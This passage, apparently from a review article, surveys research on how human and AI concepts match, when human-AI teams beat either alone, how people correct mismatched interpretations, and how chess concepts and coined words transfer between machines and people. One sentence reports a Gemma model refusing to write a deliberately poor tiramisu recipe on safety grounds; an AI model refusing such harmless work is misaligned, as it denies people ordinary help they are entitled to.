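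In further simulations, a teacher who chose examples to suit the students did very well with a class of one, but the advantage fell quickly as the class grew, because the students saw the items differently from each other. An AI system that gives everyone the same explanation is like a teacher with a very large class. Sucholutsky and colleagues also simulated a school in which they assigned students to teachers by both match and error rate. Average accuracy was 38%, compared with 37% when every student had the most accurate teacher, 33% with random assignment and 43% with the best possible assignment.

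### Learning from a few examples

For a machine that learns from people, a somewhat better match can even make things worse, according to Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as whether it is more like a cat than a dog. If the student's own representation would give a different answer to a share *ε* of such questions, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to

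1 ÷ [1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)]

| Share of answers that differ (*ε*) | Questions needed, relative to a perfect match |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | No number is enough |
| 0.9 | 1.9 |

At 0.5, the teacher's answers are no more useful to the student than coin tosses. At 0.9, they are useful again, because a student who knows that nearly all of them are reversed can correct for this. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relation, in which students with a medium match learn worst.

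Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. On natural photographs that fool most classifiers, the five models that matched people best by one measure were right 60% of the time. The five whose match was closest to average were right 10% of the time, and the five with the worst match were right 31% of the time. The best-matched models also learned new categories better from a few examples and did better on drawings and sketches of familiar objects.

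The theory may not explain why badly matched models did fairly well. It applies to a model that reverses most of people's comparisons, which is much stranger than a model that matches them poorly. Some of these models may learn well for other reasons. Every model in the BEiT family matched people very badly but learned well from few examples. Comparing existing models cannot show which explanation is right. The AligNet experiment is better evidence that a close match helps, because its researchers changed the match directly and most results on learning from single examples improved.

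In all these tests the machine had to learn categories that people had made. The relation was weaker for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used to measure the match. Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect human-like representations to help little with problems such as protein folding, where a model needs to capture physical laws and people's intuitions are poor.

### Coordinating without agreement

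Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, dispute the assumption that speakers need similar concepts to understand each other. In their example, two people who picture typical dogs of very different sizes can talk about a dog without trouble as long as size doesn't matter to the conversation. Kabbach and Herbelot call such concepts compatible, and think that communicating well depends more on avoiding conflict than on maximising agreement.

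This view fits the tangram players who could place a card without ever seeing its figure the way their partners did, and the people who adopted GPT-4.1's identifiers for puzzle pieces.

Kabbach and Herbelot's own evidence is weaker. They trained simple word models on different collections of text, such as samples of Wikipedia and research papers in computational linguistics. They split each model's representation into components, then rotated and rescaled the components of one model to fit those of another. Components that agreed closely fitted well, but so did many that seemed unrelated. Components with intermediate agreement fitted worst. They concluded that the unique parts of people's experience can make communication easier.

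That conclusion goes too far. Rotating and rescaling a space doesn't change its relative distances, so a perfect fit is possible only if both models already have the same relative distances. In the paper's small numerical example of compatibility, each pair of items is the same distance apart in both arrangements, so the usual measures of representational alignment would treat them as the same similarity space. The models also never exchanged a message.

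The same paper cites a case in which differences did cause trouble. When designers tried to build computer interfaces around verbs, people chose the same word for a function only 7% to 18% of the time. Two people who use different words for "delete" can sort it out in a sentence, but a user whose program accepts only one word has to guess it.

### Why it helps to make different mistakes

Differences between partners can also be an advantage. Suppose a person and a machine each judge the same 100 scans, and each gets 80 right. How much they gain by working together depends on how many scans both get wrong and on how well they can tell who is right when they disagree.

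| Scans both get wrong | Scans they disagree on | Total right if they choose at random | If they choose well three times in four | If they always choose well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| 4 (independent errors) | 32 | 80 | 88 | 96 |
| 0 | 40 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

A person and an AI system that make all the same mistakes can't correct each other. They can gain much from cooperating when their mistakes differ, but only if they can tell which of them to believe. They can use confidence as a guide, provided each is usually more confident when right.

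Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested this by having 145 people and five image classifiers sort 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories. A statistical model combined the answers of two people, two classifiers, or one of each, taking their confidence into account. Confidence correlated at about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, and at about 0.7 between two people or two classifiers. A mixed pair could therefore beat a pair of people or a pair of classifiers even if one of its members was less accurate alone, but only if the two were close in accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that an AI adviser should be as independent of human judgement as possible, and note that this conflicts with the aim of building models that work as human minds do.

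Adding experts can similarly improve the judgments of language models. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025), neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models tried to pick the real version of a study's abstract over one with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate, but adding a person improved every team of models when judgments were weighted by confidence. Without the confidence ratings, that advantage was no longer reliable. The researchers deliberately chose models only a little better than people, and these models are now several generations old.

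Whether an AI system makes different mistakes from a person also matters when she isn't sure how good its advice is. Byun and Wilder (2026) prove in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that she can be sure of gaining from the advice if it carries at least some information and its errors tend to go in the opposite direction from hers. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, she can be sure of gaining only if the advice is good enough, and her own judgement noisy enough, to make up for it. GPT-5's errors correlated with people's at 0.96 in forecasts of events and at 0.22 in forecasts of social science experiments. Only one of the prompts meant to make the model think differently turned a correlation negative, and the gain was small.

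The figure of 0.96 probably overstates how alike people and GPT-5 think. When an event either happens or doesn't, two forecasters who always answer 50% will have perfectly correlated errors, whatever their reasons. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* compared models with people on 828 questions from Spanish exams for health professionals and found no clear sign of shared misconceptions. When the models were wrong, they chose the most common human mistake 64% of the time, about as often as the plausibility of the options would predict.

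People may also overestimate the value of an AI system's agreement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses people who overlook that an AI system's information overlaps with their own. If a doctor and a system rely on the same shadow in a scan, the system's agreement adds little, but she may treat it as independent evidence. With enough overlap, this error outweighs the benefit of the advice.

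### What teams achieve in practice

Most of these gains come from formulas that combine answers, and people working with AI systems usually do worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as an effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Teams did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated analysis by the same group, put these figures at 0.53 and 0.35.

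The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate, teams beat both members by 0.46. When the AI system was more accurate, teams fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

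People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems studied, so the result depended on whether they knew when to overrule the machine. If people and the machine made errors independently, people settled about 86% of their disagreements with it over birds correctly. They settled only 60% of those over reviews correctly, compared with the 69% they would have got right by always accepting the machine's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust advice about it. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

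In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) formalize when a person and a machine together outperform the machine alone. If the team keeps every answer on which both agree, the person must correct more of the machine's errors than she adds by wrongly overruling it. This is hard when the machine is strong. Suppose the machine gets 90 of 100 cases right, the person gets 60 right, and their errors are independent. Then only she is right in 6 cases, and only the machine is right in 36. Even if she corrects all 6 errors, wrongly overruling the machine in 6 of the 36 cancels the gain. In seven clinical studies, Campagner and colleagues found that a large advantage for the machine could also discourage people from correcting it.

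Two medical studies show how doctors' opportunities to correct a model can disappear. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, language models failed to list the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and individual doctors named it in 30% to 38% of the cases a given model missed. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, on 40 cases. The model was never wrong on a case that most of the senior doctors, or most of the less experienced ones, got right. With the model's help, the number of cases that most of the senior doctors got right rose from 23 to 33, but the model alone got 36 right.

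The averages may still underestimate what teams can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the experiments in the 2024 review and found that most gave people little chance to learn when to trust the machine. There was tentative evidence that teams did better when people found out whether their answers had been right. Teams also did better at creating things such as texts or pictures than at choosing between options, although their advantage over the better of the person and the AI working alone was not statistically significant.

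### What a request means and how to answer it

The two bodies of research mostly concern different kinds of agreement. In the studies of complementary errors, people and machines were already answering the same question. Steyvers's participants and classifiers used the same 16 labels, and the doctors and language models all tried to name the patient's disease. They differed in how they reached an answer. The robot that doesn't represent the laptop fails at an earlier stage, because it can't interpret its owner's request.

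In the earlier example, an AI system is asked to deal with a manager's urgent messages. If she means messages with a deadline today, and the system goes by how upset the sender sounds, they will often disagree. These disagreements don't help her catch mistakes, because she decides what counts as urgent. But if the system also goes by deadlines, it helps if the two of them look for deadlines in different ways. She may skim the first lines of each message, while the system reads the attachments and finds a date she would have missed.

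A closer match should therefore help most when a person's own concept determines the right answer, or when one partner has to explain something to the other. Different concepts should help most when the answer depends on facts outside both partners, each has a fairly reliable way of finding it, and they can tell whom to believe. The wolf classifier's mistakes were quite unlike a zoologist's, but it would not help a zoologist identify wolves in summer, when there is no snow for it to rely on.

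The two kinds of agreement are not always easy to separate. A manager who sees which messages the system picked as urgent may decide that a distressed customer is urgent after all, in which case the disagreement has improved her concept of urgency. It may also be hard to change one kind of agreement in a model without changing the other. Training a vision model on human similarity judgements teaches it which distinctions people care about, but could also give it some of their blind spots. In the small comparison of six vision models, people found models with human-like broad groupings easier to understand, which might help them judge when such a model is wrong. The same training could therefore reduce the number of mistakes that one partner can correct for the other, but make the team better at correcting those it still can.

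## How can people and AI systems correct a mismatch or learn each other's concepts?

A manager may discover how an AI system interprets "urgent" only after it has sorted her messages. The two can then correct the mismatch as they work, or one can learn the other's concept. Developers can reduce mismatches beforehand, for instance by retraining a model on human judgements, but they cannot know what "urgent" will mean to one manager on a particular morning.

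### A concept built for one task

*Alignment Games*, by Hari Subramonyam, Maneesh Agrawala and Sean Follmer, starts with a request to make a science-camp poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The requester imagines fewer words and bolder shapes, but the AI system adds bright colours, rounded letters and cartoons. Both readings are reasonable, and the requester and the system may fully agree on which poster they mean and who will look at it.

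On this account, people interpret such a phrase by building a concept for the task from what they see, want and remember, rather than by looking up a fixed meaning. They make up categories like "things to save from a burning house" in much the same way. The concept has several parts. *Attributes* are the aspects that matter, such as colour or the amount of text, and each has a *value*, such as "bright" or "very little". *Relations* connect attributes; for example, larger letters need more space. *Constraints* rule out some combinations, such as playful pictures that get the science wrong. *Priorities* determine which aim gives way when two conflict. A broader *framing*, such as "museum display" or "birthday invitation", influences all the other parts.

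The two concepts of the poster might look like this:

| Part of the concept | Requester | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Amount of text, shapes | Colour, lettering, pictures |
| Values | Little text, bold shapes | Bright colours, rounded letters, cartoons |
| Priority | Readability over novelty | Novelty over readability |
| Framing | Museum display | Birthday invitation |

Suppose the requester sees the cartoons and asks for something "less childish". The system may mute the colours, which she liked, and keep all the text, because the amount of text is not one of the attributes it is using. The robot that could not represent the laptop had a similar problem. But a language model can usually take the amount of text into account once somebody mentions it, so the requester mainly has to work out what to mention.

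### Moves that correct the mismatch

The requester can change the information the system works from, for example by telling it that children will see the poster from across a school hallway. She can change how it reasons by asking it to think of a children's museum instead of a birthday party. Or she can edit the concept directly by adding the amount of text as an attribute, setting it to "very little", and ranking readability above novelty.

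Direct edits are the most precise, but she can make them only if she knows where the mismatch is. If she only senses that something is wrong, she may learn more by comparing two versions or asking the system how it understood her. A new framing can correct several things at once, but it may also spoil parts of the poster that were already right.

At present, people do most of the work of finding mismatches. *Alignment Games* suggests that systems should display their interpretation of a request so that people can edit it. One of its examples is an existing program that writes quiz questions from textbook passages but had trouble identifying what to focus on. The program could list what it treats as signs of importance, such as how often a name occurs. A teacher could then delete that item, describe what students should be able to do with the material, and give more weight to causes and effects.

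The researchers developed this framework from earlier literature and more than 200 hours of discussion, and applied it to problems that other studies had reported rather than running a controlled test. They acknowledge that a mismatch of concepts may not have caused those problems. They also leave open whether people would correct mismatches faster with these tools than by rewriting their prompts.

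A system's stated interpretation may also not reflect its internal state. If the requester deletes "cartoons" from the description and the cartoons disappear, she knows that the description affects the next poster, but the description may still be wrong about why the first poster had cartoons.

### Modelling the person and asking questions

A system that understood the requester better from the start would need fewer corrections. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), Collins and colleagues argue that an effective "thought partner" builds models of both the person and the world. Its model of the world might include the fact that most five-year-olds can read very little, and its model of the person might include her wish for children to understand the poster by themselves. The system could then infer that the poster should have fewer words, though she never asked for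 that.

Collins and colleagues contrast this approach with training ever larger models on human demonstrations and feedback. They thought such models produced fluent text but did not reason reliably about the world or other minds. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so this criticism may apply less to current ones, but the proposal does not depend on it, because a system still needs a way to work out what a particular person knows and wants.

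The simplest way to correct a mismatch is to ask. Human listeners in the tangram games readily asked questions, which often supplied the description the pair went on to use. But in the puzzle games that Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley studied, language models seldom asked for clarification, even when they were uncertain.

Those games did not show how much a team would gain if the models asked more. Questions take up the person's time too. If a question would settle the matter, it is worth asking when

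(chance of guessing wrong) × (cost of a wrong guess) > (cost of the question)

If a wrong poster wastes ten minutes of the requester's time and answering a question takes her one minute, the system should ask whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If that chance is 30%, guessing wastes three minutes of her time on average.

To follow this rule, a system needs a good estimate of its own chance of error, which the models in the puzzle games often lacked. It must also ask about the right thing. Asking the requester whether she prefers bright colours or pastels will not reveal that she wants fewer words. Showing her two quite different sketches might, because she could then object to something the system had not considered.

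### What only machines know

In these examples the person's concept is the standard, so the system should adjust. Sometimes, though, the machine has the more useful concept. The computer scientist Been Kim pictures human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M. The overlap, M∩H, is the knowledge they share, and M−H is the knowledge only machines have. A well-known candidate for M−H is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised Lee and the commentators and proved exceptionally strong.

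Chess is a good place to compare human and machine concepts, because people have written about it for centuries and programs now play it far better than people do. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports finding many human chess concepts in its network. This is better evidence than agreement between models trained on human text that different learners develop similar concepts, though it comes from a game whose rules people invented.

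The overlap may be smaller in the layers closest to a program's decision. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, or may contain the human ones in a form that is harder to detect.

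### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in M−H and tried to teach them to people. They started from chess positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. AlphaZero likely learned the concepts that distinguish the two versions late in training.

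AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and several that it rejected. They recorded the numbers its network computed at each step, written here as *z*⁺ for the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ for a rejected one. They then searched for a list of weights *v* for which

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ > *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

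The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Among the lists that met this condition, the researchers looked for the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. That list is the candidate concept, which is more present in the plan AlphaZero chose than in the plans it rejected.

For example, suppose the network computes only three numbers for each continuation: 2, 5 and 3 for the preferred one and 2, 1 and 1 for a rejected one. Either the second or the third number could be the reason for the choice. If another rejected continuation has 4, 6 and 1, only the third number is higher for the preferred continuation in both comparisons. Comparing more continuations therefore helps to isolate the concept. The method assumes that a weighted sum can represent a concept, so it will miss concepts with a more complicated form.

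### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues first tried teaching them to an AI student. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. A student that had studied the concept improved more than one that had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

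Next, the researchers checked whether each concept was new to people. They took positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games and found the main patterns in how AlphaZero's network represented each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than the patterns from grandmasters' games, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

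"New" here means poorly represented in the games people have played. A grandmaster might understand an idea but seldom get the chance to use it, or avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. The novelty test cannot distinguish such ideas from ones that no person has had.

### Teaching the grandmasters

The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

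| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

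Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in such an average) of 0.12. That error looks too small, because this pattern of rises and falls in whole numbers of puzzles should give at least 0.3. A real improvement is still a more likely explanation than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

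It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or just that AlphaZero's puzzles tend to have strange answers. The researchers raise the second possibility but think experienced players are less susceptible to it, because they look for unusual moves anyway. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have settled the matter, but only the AI students had such a comparison.

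*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that aimed to teach people a strategy for choosing the most informative examples. It compared participants who learned on their own with others who received machine-generated explanations or short explanations written by experts. Participants practised on electrical circuits and then took tests in two other areas with a related structure. The study concluded that explanations from language models were not yet sufficient to teach the strategy.

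In 1988, Donald Michie distinguished systems that merely improve with data from "ultra-strong" ones that also teach people what they have learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the same standard to scientific discoveries. Its strongest test is whether scientists taught by an AI system can then solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before.

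A machine's concept may also never spread beyond the few people who learn it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that a machine's strategy will spread only if people can recognise that it is better and learn it from each other. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, had not yet met that standard because it had not given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. The grandmasters might also struggle to pass on what they learned, since they had seen examples of the idea but had no name for it.

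### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for concepts that people and machines do not share. Existing words can describe almost anything at sufficient length, but people can't combine long descriptions as easily as they combine single words like "house" and "boat". Familiar words can also mislead. When researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it a "sentiment neuron", which suggests that it responds to exactly what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that the unit might respond to something different.

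Hewitt and his co-authors argue that the gap between human and AI concepts will widen, because systems that surpass people will know more that people don't. This is their reply to the objection that more capable models will come to share human concepts anyway. Both could happen at once, with models representing familiar objects as people do while developing new concepts in chess or biology. The three researchers also acknowledge that the proposal is limited because naming a concept does not make anyone understand it. The learner has to be capable of understanding the concept, which is why the chess study taught grandmasters and not beginners.

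One method gives a language model an embedding for a new word and adjusts only the numbers in that embedding until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. The rest of the model stays the same, so it responds to prompts without the word exactly as before.

In a first test, researchers taught a model the human concept of variety. When asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, an early Gemma model nearly always said 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of having guessed a randomly chosen number, whereas random guessing has a 69% chance after ten. A new word for "diverse" made the model's guesses much more varied.

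Another test looked at how a person could learn a concept from the machine. The researchers trained a word on answers that Gemma had rated highly. Answers that were "extremely" good in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's own rating, and "extremely not" good ones averaged 3.2. When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, the model refused, citing safety. A person could infer from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly, and it did give many refusals low ratings.

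### Can a model explain its new words?

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly on Gemma 3 4B, a small model. They taught it seven new words for concepts such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers, using 2,100 training examples for each. On average, a new word moved the model's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the examples. The word for long answers had the weakest effect, at 36%.

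The researchers then asked the model what the words meant. It had never seen definitions of them, but it often gave useful descriptions. To check these descriptions, they had a stronger model condense them into an instruction, which they used in place of the new word. On average, the instruction produced 83% of the change in behaviour, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonym for each concept.

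Some synonyms worked for models but made no sense to people. Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. Both models come from Google, so similar training may explain the shared association. A person who saw only the word "lack" would probably have misunderstood the concept.

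Even a longer description that works on a model may mislead a person. Gemma was trained on deliberately incorrect replies as examples of "wrong answers", but the description mentioned cut-off sentences and random strings of characters. Using that description made the answers more wrong than the examples, at 127% of the intended change. The test shows that a description has the right kind of effect on a model, but not that it would tell a reader what the word means.

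New words were most useful where people have no ready name for the concept. One new word stood for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual ones. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples. Examples worked better for short answers, with a success rate of 92% compared with 74% for the new word.

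Models can perform poorly on new words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which replacing a single word with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation performance on average. Those models had not been trained on the new words, so the result shows why such training matters.

These experiments tested what models do with the words and did not include human learners. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a test for people in which a model teaches someone its concept through examples and quizzes, and the person then predicts how the concept applies to new cases. For example, if the model's concept of a good answer includes flowery language, a successful learner should be able to predict which of two unfamiliar answers the model will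 prefer.

### Who should change, and at what cost?

| Approach | Who changes | Main cost | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mismatch during work | Usually the system, for one task | The person's time | See whether later results fit without further correction |
| Asking questions first | The system, for one task | Interruptions | Compare the time spent on questions with the time saved on mistakes |
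| Retraining on human judgements | The system, for all its users | Many judgements and further training | Collect people's judgements of new items |
| Teaching people by example | The person | Hours of study, often by experts | Set new problems and compare with a control group |
| Inventing a word | The system's vocabulary and the person | Examples for each word, and learning it | Test whether both use the word alike in new cases |

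The partner whose concept is less useful for the task should usually change it. It would be odd to train the requester to want cartoons or AlphaZero to overlook good moves. The choice also depends on how long the benefit will last. Correcting a system in conversation takes little effort, but the person may have to repeat the correction if the system does not retain it, as GPT-4.1 did not in the puzzle games. A new word can be used in many conversations, but developers will probably have to teach it again to each new model. Training a model once to prefer short names that listeners understand can benefit many users, although it cannot supply a name for every concept.

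Success is easier to check when the person already knows what she wants, as the requester does when she sees whether the poster is right. The grandmasters could not judge AlphaZero's concepts that way, so the researchers used AlphaZero's own moves as the standard, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero wins. In fields where results are slow or disputed, a person who learns a machine's concept perfectly could also learn its mistakes.
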